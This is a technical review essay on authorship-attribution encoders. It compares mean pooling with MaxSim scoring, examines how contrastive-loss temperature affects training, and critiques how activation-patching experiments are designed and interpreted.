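| 2 | 0.060 | 0.258 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0.121 | 0.452 | 0.485 |
| 8 | 0.211 | 0.659 | 0.690 |
| 10 | 0.246 | 0.714 | 0.740 |

The text and the tables conflict, and the paper gives no way to tell which is wrong. The test code may have kept making random cuts, as in training, or the scores may come from a different version of the model. Either way, the scores would show only that irregular patches work slightly worse than regular ones.

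If the model did use one vector per passage at test time, the test would be a reverse swap, from a form of MaxSim in training to mean pooling. The model trained with random patches averaging three tokens, so a four-sentence passage had around 44 of them. A recall of 0.452 would then mean that an averaged vector closes 91% of the gap between mean pooling and MaxSim, and the share would be between 90% and 95% at the other lengths in the table. Mean pooling could therefore carry most of the authorship signal, and the mean-pooling model would have failed to learn it for some other reason.

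The released models don't include this one. Scoring the released MaxSim model with mean pooling would be nearly as informative and would require no training.

### What the style probes can show

In a follow-up study, the same group trained linear probes at every layer of three authorship encoders and E5 to find out whether the encoders had learned different things. Each probe predicts a stylistic measurement of the passage, such as its average word length or how often it uses "the". The table gives the best $R^2$ across layers for the five most readable features. An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

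| Feature | Averaging model | MaxSim | Two-token patches | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.576 |
| Frequency of "we" | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.505 | 0.493 |
| Frequency of "the" | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Full stops | 0.493 | 0.468 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
| Colons | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.463 |

The layer profiles also look nearly identical. The researchers concluded that the encoders make the same stylistic information available, and that the performance gap more plausibly comes from how the scorers use it.

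That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the swap, in which the same scorer got very different results from two of the encoders. The probes are also poorly suited to comparing a MaxSim encoder with a mean-pooling encoder, because they average the token vectors first. The two encoders could have the same averages even if their individual token vectors differed in ways that affect only MaxSim scores.

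The choice of features makes a difference even less likely. Average word length and the frequency of "the" are averages over the words of a passage. As we saw earlier, a linear probe can estimate such quantities from the averaged embeddings alone, and we see no reason why authorship training would remove this information, so we expect similar results from almost any encoder.

E5 supports this reading. It had no authorship training, yet its results look just like those of the encoders that did, so these probes can't detect the effects of authorship training, let alone differences between two kinds of it. The researchers take E5's results as a sign that the features come from pretraining, which is probably true. All four encoders also score exactly 0.496 for "the", which is odd because E5 has a different base model. Something other than the encoder, such as the data used for probing, may be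 limiting the score.

Authorship training does seem to change the results of probes for other properties. In *Layered Insights*, Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer encoder to recognise who wrote Reddit comments, with a separate projection and loss at each layer. They then ran a benchmark of more than 200 linguistic probing datasets on the trained model and on the model it started from. Before authorship training, probes for word structure, syntax, meaning and discourse all scored best at layer 3. Afterwards, probes for syntax still scored best at layer 3, but those for word structure scored best at layer 4 and those for discourse at the embeddings and layer 6. Scores for meaning and discourse also fell relative to those for word structure and syntax. The comparison is imperfect because the probes read 512-number projections in the trained model and 768-number vectors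 in the original, and Alshomary and colleagues warn that probing may not be very reliable.

A more useful probe would use one token's vector at a time. Suppose it can predict how often a passage uses "the" from a single noun's vector in the MaxSim encoder, but not from the same noun's vector in the mean-pooling encoder. That would show that the MaxSim encoder has learned to store information about the whole passage in individual token vectors. It would need to do this to compare word frequencies, because MaxSim itself can't count words.

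### The temperature problem

Kulumba and colleagues chose a training temperature of 0.5 for all the authorship models to suit MaxSim's large sums. Mean pooling's score is a single cosine, so it doesn't need such a high temperature.

Consider a mean-pooling model that has learned the task perfectly. The positive has a cosine of 1 with the anchor, and all 256 negatives have a cosine of 0. The positive's share of the total weight is

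$$\pi_p=\frac{e^{1/0.5}}{e^{1/0.5}+256\,e^{0}}=\frac{7.39}{263.39}\approx 0.028$$

So the loss assigns a perfect answer a probability of about 3%. Negative cosines would raise that probability, but the cosines can't be far below zero on average. Every passage in the batch also serves as an anchor, and the average cosine between $n$ vectors can't be lower than $-1/(n-1)$, which is close to zero for hundreds of vectors. At a temperature of 0.05, the same scores would give the positive a probability of more than 99.9999%.

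A low probability wouldn't matter by itself, because search depends only on the order of the scores. The trouble is its effect on which passages the training pushes apart. As Wang and Liu showed in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020), the share of the total push that goes to negative $n$ is

$$r_n=\frac{e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in\mathcal{N}}e^{s(a,k)/\tau}}$$

Suppose one negative has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor and the other 255 are at 0. At a temperature of 0.05, almost all of the push away from the anchor goes to the similar negative. At 0.5, that negative gets 2.3%, and the rest goes to passages the model already separates well.

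At the same temperature, MaxSim weights negatives much less evenly. If one negative's tokens match the anchor's 0.05 better on average than another's, the difference over 133 tokens is 6.65, and the closer negative is pushed away about 600,000 times as hard. Kulumba and colleagues argue that InfoNCE automatically concentrates on the hardest negatives, and that this teaches the encoder to ignore topic. The argument works for their MaxSim model but hardly applies to their mean-pooling model.

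We can put the scorers on a common scale by dividing each sum by its number of terms, which has to come with an equal reduction in temperature to leave the loss unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues use the same conversion in their retrieval experiments, where a temperature of 1/320 on averaged MaxSim scores reproduces the plain sum over 320 query tokens. For four-sentence passages it gives roughly these values, ignoring the punctuation that the MaxSim model masks:

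| Scorer | Terms in the score | Equivalent temperature | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSim | 133 | 0.004 | 0.485 |
| Two-token patches | 67 | 0.007 | 0.497 |
| Three-token patches | 45 | 0.011 | 0.495 |
| Four-token patches | 34 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| Five-token patches | 27 | 0.019 | 0.478 |
| Mean pooling | 1 | 0.5 | 0.121 |

The equivalence is only rough, since averaged MaxSim scores tend to vary less between passages than cosines of means do. Even so, the temperature could explain why recall barely changes up to five-token patches and then collapses. But the number of vectors also falls from 27 to 1 at that point, so a real bottleneck would also fit these results.

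Temperature would also explain the learned-patch anomaly, if that model did use one vector at test time. It would have trained on sums of about 44 terms, with strong pressure on hard negatives, then switched to an average for testing.

### How bad is 0.5?

Kim and Kim (2025), in *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning*, analysed a simple case in which the positive has a cosine of $C$ with the anchor and every negative has a cosine of $-C$. Ideally, the gradient should be strong when $C$ is near 0 and fade as $C$ approaches 1. At a temperature of 0.5, their formula gives a gradient that falls from 2 at $C = 0$ to 0.07 at $C = 1$ with one negative, but only from 3.98 to 3.30 with 256. With that many negatives, the gradient is almost as strong for a perfect arrangement as for a useless one, so it gives little indication of where the model is still making mistakes. Kim and Kim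 conclude that the right temperature depends on the number of negatives and that no single value suits every task.

Doubling the number of negatives should make this worse for mean pooling, since the best achievable probability in the earlier example would drop from 2.8% to 1.4%. Kulumba and colleagues tried 512 negatives but reported results only for MaxSim, which improved slightly.

Developers of single-vector encoders usually choose much lower temperatures. *SimCSE* tuned the temperature to 0.05. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) trains ModernBERT-base for both single-vector search and late interaction, and uses a temperature of 0.02 in its contrastive losses. Agarwal and colleagues trained single-vector and multi-vector models separately and gave each settings suited to its scorer.

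A high temperature can work well, however. In *Sentence Embeddings using Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), sentence encoders did best at 1.0, the highest value in the reported range. Those encoders also trained on labels with a second loss, which may have made up for a weak contrastive signal. Wang and Liu found that very low temperatures also do harm, because they push apart texts or images that are similar.

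Wang and Liu also tested, on images, a loss that pushes equally on all negatives, as the ordinary loss does at an infinite temperature. Results were clearly worse than with the ordinary loss, but became competitive when they trained only on the hard negatives. Every HALvest-Contrastive triplet includes a field-matched negative, which should help in the same way. But the easy negatives remain in the batch, and at a temperature of 0.5 they greatly outweigh the field-matched one.

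### Alignment and uniformity

The geometry of the trained encoders offers some further evidence. Kulumba and colleagues report two measures for each. Alignment, $\alpha$, is the average squared distance between passages by the same author. Uniformity, $u$, measures how widely random passages spread out:

$$u=\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-2\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the unit vectors of two random passages, and 2 is the usual constant. Lower values are supposed to be better for both measures.

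| Model | Alignment | Uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT before training | 0.069 | −0.171 |
| Mean pooling | 0.154 | −2.000 |
| MaxSim | 0.091 | −0.331 |
| One patch per word | 0.098 | −0.378 |
| Two-token patches | 0.201 | −0.717 |
| Three-token patches | 0.320 | −1.150 |
| Four-token patches | 0.438 | −1.565 |
| Five-token patches | 0.519 | −1.909 |

Neither measure predicts performance. Five-token patches have the worst alignment, more than three times that of mean pooling, yet find four times as many right answers. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that mean pooling fails because it spreads passages out without bringing those by the same author particularly close together. But closeness has to be judged against the overall spread. Because of how the formula averages, the mean squared distance between random passages is at least $-u/2$, which is 1.0 for mean pooling. The mean squared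 distance between same-author passages is 0.154, less than a sixth of that between random ones. For MaxSim, the same calculation shows only that the ratio is at most 55%.

By this measure, the mean-pooling model separates authors very well on average but ranks them badly. This can happen because search depends on the few wrong passages closest to the anchor, which barely affect an average over random pairs. Training that pushes equally on every negative would produce this pattern of wide general spread and poor discrimination between near neighbours. The evidence is only suggestive, because the paper doesn't specify which vectors the measures use for models that keep several per passage.

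A comparison with E5 shows the same pattern. In a sample of 4,000 triplets, the mean-pooling model gave same-author pairs a cosine 0.30 higher on average than different-author pairs, while E5's difference was only 0.029. E5 still ranks the positive above the negative in 78.9% of triplets, so its similarity scores are related to authorship, although Kulumba and colleagues take the small difference to mean that they are almost unrelated to it. E5's cosines occupy a narrow range, in which a small difference can be enough to get the order right.

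### Which reruns would tell

To test whether the temperature explains the four-fold gap, one could retrain the mean-pooling model at temperatures such as 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, choose the best on validation data, and keep everything else fixed. If Recall@20 on four-sentence passages rises from 0.121 to about 0.45, the temperature caused most of the gap. If it stays below 0.2 at every setting, averaging itself becomes a much more likely cause.

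A second run could test the same idea by dividing the MaxSim score by the number of anchor tokens and training at 0.5. The score would still depend on every token but would have the same narrow range as a cosine. A large drop in recall would show that MaxSim's success depends on the scale of its scores as well as on token matching.

Temperature may also affect the layer profiles. An encoder trained at a temperature that puts little weight on hard negatives may rely on simple cues, such as field and common vocabulary, that lower layers can already supply. It could then gather its signal early, whatever the pooling rule. Patching the retuned mean-pooling model would show whether its consolidation layer stays near 10 or moves up towards MaxSim's 16.

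## What activation patching can and cannot locate

The consolidation layers in the authorship study, 10 for averaging and 16 for MaxSim, come from activation patching. The layer at which a patch starts to work depends on which vectors the researcher copies. A patch that replaces every token vector restores the output completely at every layer, so its curve is flat. A curve can rise with depth only if the patch leaves something out, and the rise shows at which layer information reaches the part the researcher copied.

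### Three runs and a ratio

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of one model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes an input that produces the behaviour of interest, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupt run, the model processes a similar input with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
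3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupt input again, but at one layer the researcher overwrites some of its vectors with the saved clean ones. The later layers then run as usual.

If the patched run answers "Paris", the copied vectors were enough to switch the answer. To measure partial effects, researchers compute the recovery:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{\text{patched score}-\text{corrupt score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{corrupt score}}$$

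The score, written $s$ below, can be any measure of the output, such as how much more likely the model is to output "Paris" than "Rome". Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it restores the clean score, but it can also fall outside that range. A score that only counts right answers can make a gradual rise look like a jump.

Activation patching can locate only the parts of the model that process the difference between the two inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives three ways to vary a prompt about the Colosseum. Translating the prompt into Italian locates where the model represents the language, replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where it processes the landmark, and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates where it selects the fact to recall. Patching misses parts that treat both inputs alike, even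 if they are essential.

The results also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the key words for similar ones with adding random noise to their embeddings. When they patched groups of neighbouring feedforward layers in GPT-2 XL, a text generator, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. They recommend swapping words, because noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally sees and may break its usual mechanisms.

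### Sufficient or necessary

Copying clean vectors into the corrupt run tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupt vectors into the clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the vectors they replace. The two tests can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that depends on components A and B.

| How C works | Copy clean A into the corrupt run | Copy corrupt A into the clean run |
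|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupt | Breaks the behaviour |
| C needs only one of them | Restores the behaviour | No effect, because B takes over |

Real models contain both patterns. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components compensated for about 70% of a damaged component's contribution, so testing whether that component was necessary would badly understate its importance.

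Sufficiency doesn't show where the work happened either. In another of their examples, a small model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A first-layer attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a second-layer neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", even though the attention head still receives the wrong words in the corrupt run, because the saved output already contains the results of the earlier steps. A successful patch therefore identifies one cross-section of the computation, and the decisive step may have come earlier.

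### Why replacing a whole layer locates nothing

Let $\mathbf{H}^{(\ell)}$ be all the token vectors after layer $\ell$. Let $F_\ell$ be everything the model does next, including the remaining layers and the readout, and let $M$ be the mask, which determines which positions can attend to each other and which ones the readout counts. The clean score is then

$$s_{\text{clean}} = F_\ell\big(\mathbf{H}^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}};\,M\big)$$

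Now replace every token vector in the corrupt run. If the two inputs have the same length and mask, $F_\ell$ receives exactly what it received in the clean run:

$$s_{\text{patched}}^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(\mathbf{H}^{(\ell)}_{\text{clean}};\,M\big) = s_{\text{clean}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r^{(\ell)} = 1 \text{ for every } \ell$$

This is true whatever the model has learned, even if its weights are random, provided the clean and corrupt scores differ. At layer 0, the patch amounts to giving the model the clean text. The reverse patch is no more informative, because it turns the clean run into the corrupt one at every layer.

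If the researcher copies only a group of positions $C$ and leaves the others, $U$, the score becomes

$$s_{\text{patched}}^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(\mathbf{H}^{C}_{\text{clean}},\,\mathbf{H}^{U}_{\text{corrupt}};\,M\big)$$

Recovery can now differ from 1 only if some vector in $U$ differs between the runs and that difference affects the score. The layer curve tracks how information moves between the two groups.

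In a toy example, a two-layer model processes two tokens, each represented by a single number. Token 1 starts at 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupt run, and token 2 starts at 0 in both. Layer 1 doubles token 1, layer 2 adds token 1 to token 2, and the score is the final value of token 2. The clean run goes from (1, 0) to (2, 0) to (2, 2), while the corrupt run stays at (0, 0). The table gives the recovery from each patch.

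| Copy after | Token 1 only | Token 2 only | Both tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (embeddings) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The curve for token 2 rises at layer 2, when the information reaches that token. The curve for token 1 falls at the same layer, because the score no longer depends on token 1. No column shows that layer 1 did the doubling, because these patches detect information moving from one token to another, but not what a layer does to a token's own vector.

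The pooling rule also affects the partial curves. If the score is the mean of the two final values, copying either token after layer 2 gives a recovery of 0.5, and the earlier rows don't change. The curve for token 2 now ends at half its former height, even though the two layers compute the same thing as before.

### When the conditions fail

The proof fails when the inputs differ in length. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) patches text generators by copying vectors only up to the length of the shorter prompt. If the corrupt prompt is longer, its last tokens, including the one from which the model begins its answer, keep their corrupt vectors. These few tokens can then make the curve vary with depth. The authorship study replaces a negative passage's vectors with those of the positive passage, and Kulumba and colleagues allow the two passages to differ by up to five tokens.

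The proof also assumes that nothing after layer $\ell$ reads directly from the layers below $\ell$. A readout that mixes several layers, as in the averaging authorship model, violates this assumption because, after a patch at layer 12, the mixture still includes corrupt vectors from layers 0 to 11.

The proof also does not cover copying the output of only one component, such as a layer's attention, even at every position. The rest of the residual stream is still corrupted in that case.

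### Patches that have to work

A complete patch is a good test of the code because its result is known in advance. Jiang (2026) used one in *Refit the Probe* on Mamba-130M, a sequence model without attention, fine-tuned to track whether a string has an odd number of ones or how deeply its brackets are nested. When Jiang copied the vector at the answer position after the last of the 24 blocks, recovery was 1.000 on both tasks. It had to be, because the only remaining steps were a normalisation and a classifier that read only that vector.

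The informative result came one block earlier, where recovery was 0.975 for odd and even and 0.984 for brackets. High recovery wasn't guaranteed there, because the last block could still have brought in corrupt information from other positions. By then, that position nearly determined the answer, though Jiang's result doesn't show where the model computed it.

The same reasoning raises doubts about a null result in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026). Marín gave text generators a question followed by either a right or a wrong one-token answer, then copied the state of the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, one layer at a time. Average recovery was about 0 in LLaMA-2 13B, about 0.2 in Mistral 7B, and 1 or more in StableLM-2 at every layer, including the first. Marín excluded StableLM-2, arguing that a valid patch can't recover the answer from the input to the first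 layer.

If the two inputs differ only in the last token, a valid patch should in fact give a recovery of 1 at every layer. Tokens in these models attend only to earlier tokens, so all the other vectors are identical, and copying the last token's vector replaces everything that differs. The low values that Marín kept are therefore at least as suspicious as the high ones. One possible cause is that some answers were longer than one token, since the sample answers in the study's appendix are whole sentences. A patch on the last token would then leave the rest of the wrong answer in place. StableLM-2 also has a problem, because a complete patch can't give a recovery above 1. Marín traces the problem to code that copied vectors from the wrong layer. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the null result is poor evidence that no single layer handles the task.

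### What a silent stretch means

Patching a single token in the lower layers often has no visible effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) instructs a text generator not to use a certain word, then replaces the vector at one position with the vector from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this patch changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01. In cases where the model had obeyed the instruction, the same patch raised the probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. The small early effects don't show that the lower layers ignore the instruction. The paper notes that later layers can still read the instruction from other positions, which undoes an early patch to one position.

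*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a layer may contribute to a task even when patching the final token there has no detectable effect. The model, a 36-layer text generator, classifies goals as short-term or long-term. Copying the final token's vector had no detectable effect in layers 0 to 19, and about 80% of the recovery came in layers 20 to 27. But when the researchers copied the output of each layer's feedforward part at all 34 positions, layers 8 to 11 had some of the largest effects. The output of these layers was spread over the earlier tokens and reached the final token only through later attention layers. Someone who saw only the final-token results might wrongly conclude that the model began the task at layer 20.

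### Following a name through an encoder

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration in an encoder. It studies Laya, an encoder built on ModernBERT-large that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option in the input consists of a marker token, a short name and a one-sentence description. After 28 encoder layers and a small two-layer head, the model outputs one score for each option at its marker.

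Users write their rules in the option descriptions, but Laya often follows the option names. Khan and colleagues showed this by moving each name onto the next option's description, so that "billing", for example, might be paired with the description of technical problems. Across 951 synthetic questions, their fine-tuned version of Laya chose the option with the right name 58.8% of the time and the one with the right description 33.1%.

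For patching, the clean input has the original names and the corrupt input has the swapped ones. The score is how far the correctly described option leads its best competitor. Khan and colleagues number layers from zero, so their layer 0 is the first layer of the encoder, not its embeddings. The table shows recovery on 160 questions.

| Vectors copied | Layer 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
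| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Name tokens | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers, names and descriptions | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This is the two-token example in a real encoder, with the names as token 1 and the markers as token 2. Most of the information moves from the names to the markers between layers 13 and 16, and some moves as late as about layer 20. On 160 questions of other types, patching the markers restored 0.14 of the lead at layer 15 and 0.70 at layer 16. In all five versions of the model that Khan and colleagues patched, the layer at which patching the markers first restored half the lead was between 13 and 17.

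The bottom row is nearly flat, as the proof predicts, and doesn't reveal the transfer on its own. The joint patch covers almost everything that differs between the runs, so it restores at least 0.86 at every layer on both sets of questions. It probably falls short of 1 in the lower layers because 14% of the options received a new name with a different number of tokens, and Khan and colleagues couldn't copy the name vectors for those.

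The restoration scores can sum to more than 1 because they aren't shares of a whole. At layer 16, patching the markers restores 0.90 and patching the names restores 0.56, for a total of 1.46. Either patch can work at that depth because later layers can still use clean names to correct the markers, and corrupt names do little damage to markers that are already clean.

The two big jumps in the marker curve are at layers 13 and 16, where tokens attend only to their neighbours. So the jumps don't come from this encoder's full-attention layers (0, 3, 6 and so on up to 27) either. A name stands right next to its marker, which makes it easy for a local layer to carry information from one to the other.

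### Which layers the shortcut needs

All these patches copy clean vectors into the corrupt run, so they test only sufficiency. To test necessity, Khan and colleagues used attention knockouts, which prevent chosen tokens from attending to others. With the names swapped, they stopped each marker from attending to its own option's name and counted how often the model still followed the name.

| Layers blocked | Follows the name |
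|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 14 to 17 | 16.2% |
| 16 to 19 | 15.0% |
| All 28 | 3.8% |

Blocking layers 0 to 7 had almost no effect, so the knockouts locate the effect in the same part of the encoder as the patches do. They also show that several layers contribute. Layer 16 had the largest effect of any single layer, at 41.2 points, but layers 13, 17 and 20 each accounted for at least five points. No single attention head was responsible, since disabling one changed the rate by at most 8.8 points. The jump at layer 16 shows where the markers contain enough information to determine the answer, but some of that information reached them in earlier layers.

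Whether the model needs these connections depends on what else it can use. With the original names in place, blocking the connections in layers 14 to 17 hardly changed accuracy (90.0% against 90.3%), but the descriptions also point to the right answer in that case. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions, accuracy on the full set of questions was 83.8%. Blocking the connections in the same layers then lowered it to 61.5%, and blocking them at every layer lowered it to 12.7%.

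A second fine-tuned version shows how easily a backup can mislead. Khan and colleagues trained it on extra examples with changed names, and it followed the name in only 11.2% of the patching sample. When they blocked the markers from reading the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the rate rose to 55.9%. The model was still reading the names, but the descriptions were overriding them.

### Decodable at layer 0, sufficient at layer 16

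Khan and colleagues also trained linear probes on the marker vectors. A probe could identify the option's name with at least 90% accuracy at layer 0, but copying clean markers restored almost none of the lead until layer 13 and most of it only at layer 16. So in one model, the name is available at the markers about 16 layers before those vectors are enough to determine the answer.

All markers start with the same embedding, so the first attention layer must already pass on enough information to tell the names apart. This information could be slight or even indirect, since a probe could infer the name from the marker's position if options of one type always appear in the same order. Either way, the model seems to make little use of it, because blocking the markers from attending to the names in the early layers barely affects the shortcut.

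The size of the gap depends on what the probe predicts. Another probe predicted whether an option carries the right name for the text, which requires the model to have related the two. Its score became clearly higher than that of the matching probe for descriptions at layer 16, the same layer where patching locates the transfer. A probe for a property closer to the decision can therefore agree with patching much better than a probe for the information used to make it.

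Researchers sometimes delete the direction that a probe found to test whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Khan and colleagues did this for the markers, and the shortcut rate stayed at 75.0% in every window of layers they edited. They drew no conclusion from this because the edit changed the gap between the competing options less than deleting a random direction did.

Jiang shows why such tests can fail even when the edit is strong. Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first copy, although the information is still there, and stays the same if it uses the second, although the model may depend entirely on $y$. In Jiang's experiments, new probes recovered the original accuracy after the deletion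 in nearly every case.

Jiang therefore repeated the deletion, training a new probe each time and stopping when no probe could read the value or after 256 directions. In the Mamba model that tracks odd and even, deleting one direction had barely reduced accuracy. Deleting the larger set removed 89% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 1% for an equal number of random directions. Probes could still read the value better than chance, so the removal was incomplete even then. The vectors near the end of that model were therefore both sufficient, as the patch had shown, and necessary, which the single deletion had not shown.

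## Layer-by-layer patching of the authorship encoders

Kulumba and colleagues patched three authorship encoders and found that the MaxSim model consolidates its signal six layers later than the averaging model. The difference appears in every group of passages they tested. But the patch they describe should restore the correct ranking at every layer, and their averaging model uses a mixture of layers instead of only the last one. So although the three models clearly respond differently to patching, we can't yet conclude that averaging makes an encoder gather its authorship signal earlier.

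### The experiment

The researchers patched an averaging model, a MaxSim model and a model that scores two-token patches, all trained from ModernBERT-base. They used 148 triplets from ten author-sets (single authors or groups of co-authors), with passages of about 130 tokens. The clean run scored the anchor against the positive, and the corrupt run scored it against the negative. In the patched run, the researchers overwrote the negative's token vectors at one layer with the positive's.

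Rank recovery is the share of triplets in which the patch restores the correct ranking. The researchers kept only triplets that the model ranks correctly without a patch, because the others have no correct ranking to restore.

The triplets come in three tiers. In tiers A and B, the anchor and the negative can overlap in topic, while tier C involves a shift in field-specific vocabulary. The models got so many tier B triplets wrong that only 28 to 33 remained. That range suggests that the remaining set differed somewhat between models, so part of any difference between the curves could come from the different triplets. For example, an averaging model that succeeds mainly on easy triplets might seem to consolidate early because easy triplets need less processing. Using only the triplets that all three models rank correctly would remove this problem.

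A patch also transfers the positive's subject and technical terms, so the curves may reflect the author's speciality as well as style. The tiers partly address this, because the gap would probably change between them if topic explained all of it.

### Three curves

| | Averaging model | MaxSim | Two-token patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank recovery crosses 0.5 | About layer 9 | About layer 15 | By layer 15 |
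| Rank recovery exceeds 0.75 | Layer 10 | Layer 16 | Layer 15 |

All three curves are roughly S-shaped. The averaging model reaches nearly perfect recovery by layer 13, and the MaxSim model reaches at least 0.90 by layer 20. Before they rise, the curves dip below 0.5, and the dip is deeper for MaxSim, at about 0.3 to 0.4 from layer 3 to layer 12. On tier C, all three models start slightly above 0.5 at layers 0 to 2, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to simple syntactic statistics in the early layers.

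They consider 148 triplets enough to establish the six-layer gap but too few to distinguish MaxSim from two-token patches. The triplets also come from only ten author-sets, which adds to the uncertainty. They still conclude that two-token patches belong with MaxSim rather than halfway between MaxSim and averaging, which is reasonable because a two-token patch averages very little.

Larger patches would be a better test, and Kulumba and colleagues expect them to lead to earlier consolidation. They call the experiment unnecessary for their main result, but it would bear directly on their explanation of the performance gap. The model with five-token patches finds almost as many right answers as the MaxSim model. If it consolidated at layer 10, early consolidation couldn't be what makes the averaging model so much worse. Consolidation at layer 16 would be evidence against the theory that more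 averaging moves the signal to earlier layers.

### What did the patch leave out?

If the patch replaces every token vector and the passages match in length, the MaxSim model's rank recovery should be 1 at every layer, as the previous section showed. But the reported MaxSim curve is near 0.5 at the bottom of the network and lower in the layers above.

The permitted difference of five tokens is unlikely to explain why recovery is 0.3 rather than 1. If five of 130 tokens keep their corrupt vectors, about 96% of the passage is still clean.

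The averaging model's small score changes also suggest an incomplete patch. With a complete patch, the model would compute every later layer from the positive's vectors, so the last layer's mean would become the positive's mean. Kulumba and colleagues instead explain the small changes by saying that restoring one layer barely moves the mean.

The shape of the curve depends on what the patch actually copied:

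| Vectors copied at one layer | Expected MaxSim curve | Expected curve for a mixture of layers |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1 at every layer | Starts at 1 and may fall |
| All but about five tokens | Probably close to 1 throughout | Starts close to 1 and may fall |
| A much smaller group of tokens | Can rise with depth | Can rise with depth, possibly earlier |
| Only one component's output, such as attention | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

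The reported curves fit only the last two rows. Of those two, only patching a small group of tokens would measure something close to what Kulumba and colleagues mean by consolidation.

The patching code could also have a bug. Warner and colleagues designed ModernBERT to remove padding and join the texts in a batch into one long sequence. Code that expects each text in its own row could copy vectors to the wrong positions, or even into the wrong text. This is speculation, but easy to check. Copying every vector between two passages of identical length should reproduce the clean MaxSim score exactly at every layer, and if it doesn't, the code is at fault.

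The model card for *deep-stylometry-modernbert-mean* links to the code repository needed to load the released models. If the repository also contains the patching script, it should show what the researchers copied. Without that information, the curves cannot be fully interpreted. Kulumba and colleagues list limitations concerning the choice of encoder, the patch size and the number of triplets, but don't address this problem.

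Even a clearly specified patch of this kind would test only sufficiency, but Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the scorer determines where stylistic structure becomes "causally necessary". Testing necessity requires the reverse patch, from the negative into the positive's run. In their abstract, they write more cautiously that the scorer "appears to determine" where the signal consolidates.

### The averaging model reads many layers

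The averaging model in the patching study is a "layerwise" model, which mixes the layers before it averages the tokens. The design comes from Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *IDIOLEX*, who trained encoders to represent dialect and style in Spanish and Arabic. They reasoned that transformers encode different information in different layers, so they let the model learn how much weight to give each one:

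$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\beta_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\beta_\ell = 1$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector for the whole text, and $\beta_\ell$ is the learned weight of layer $\ell$. This version is simplified. Kantharuban and colleagues also centre the vectors and scale them to length 1, and the mix might not include layer 0.

In their earlier study, Kulumba and colleagues trained layerwise models with and without centring. These did only slightly better than plain mean pooling on validation data, so the researchers dropped them before the final tests. The recall of 0.121, the low score in the four-fold performance gap, therefore comes from a plain mean-pooling model, while the early consolidation layer comes from a layerwise one. Even if their accuracy is similar, the two models can respond very differently to a patch because they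 read different layers.

If the patch copies every token vector at layer $\ell$, the mix still includes corrupt vectors from the layers below, and the text's vector becomes

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{patched}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{k<\ell}\beta_k\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}_n^{(k)} + \sum_{k\ge\ell}\beta_k\,\bar{\mathbf{h}}_p^{(k)}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_n^{(k)}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_p^{(k)}$ are the negative's and the positive's averages at layer $k$. The clean share of the mix shrinks as the patch moves up. With equal weights on 23 layers, it would be 57% for a patch at layer 10 and only 4% for one at layer 22. A complete patch should therefore have less effect on this model in higher layers, whereas the reported curve rises.

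An incomplete patch could make the curve rise early. In the MaxSim model, a patch at layer 10 has to pass through twelve more layers, where corrupt tokens can dilute it. The layerwise model can use the patched vectors at layer 10 or soon afterwards, if its mix gives those layers enough weight.

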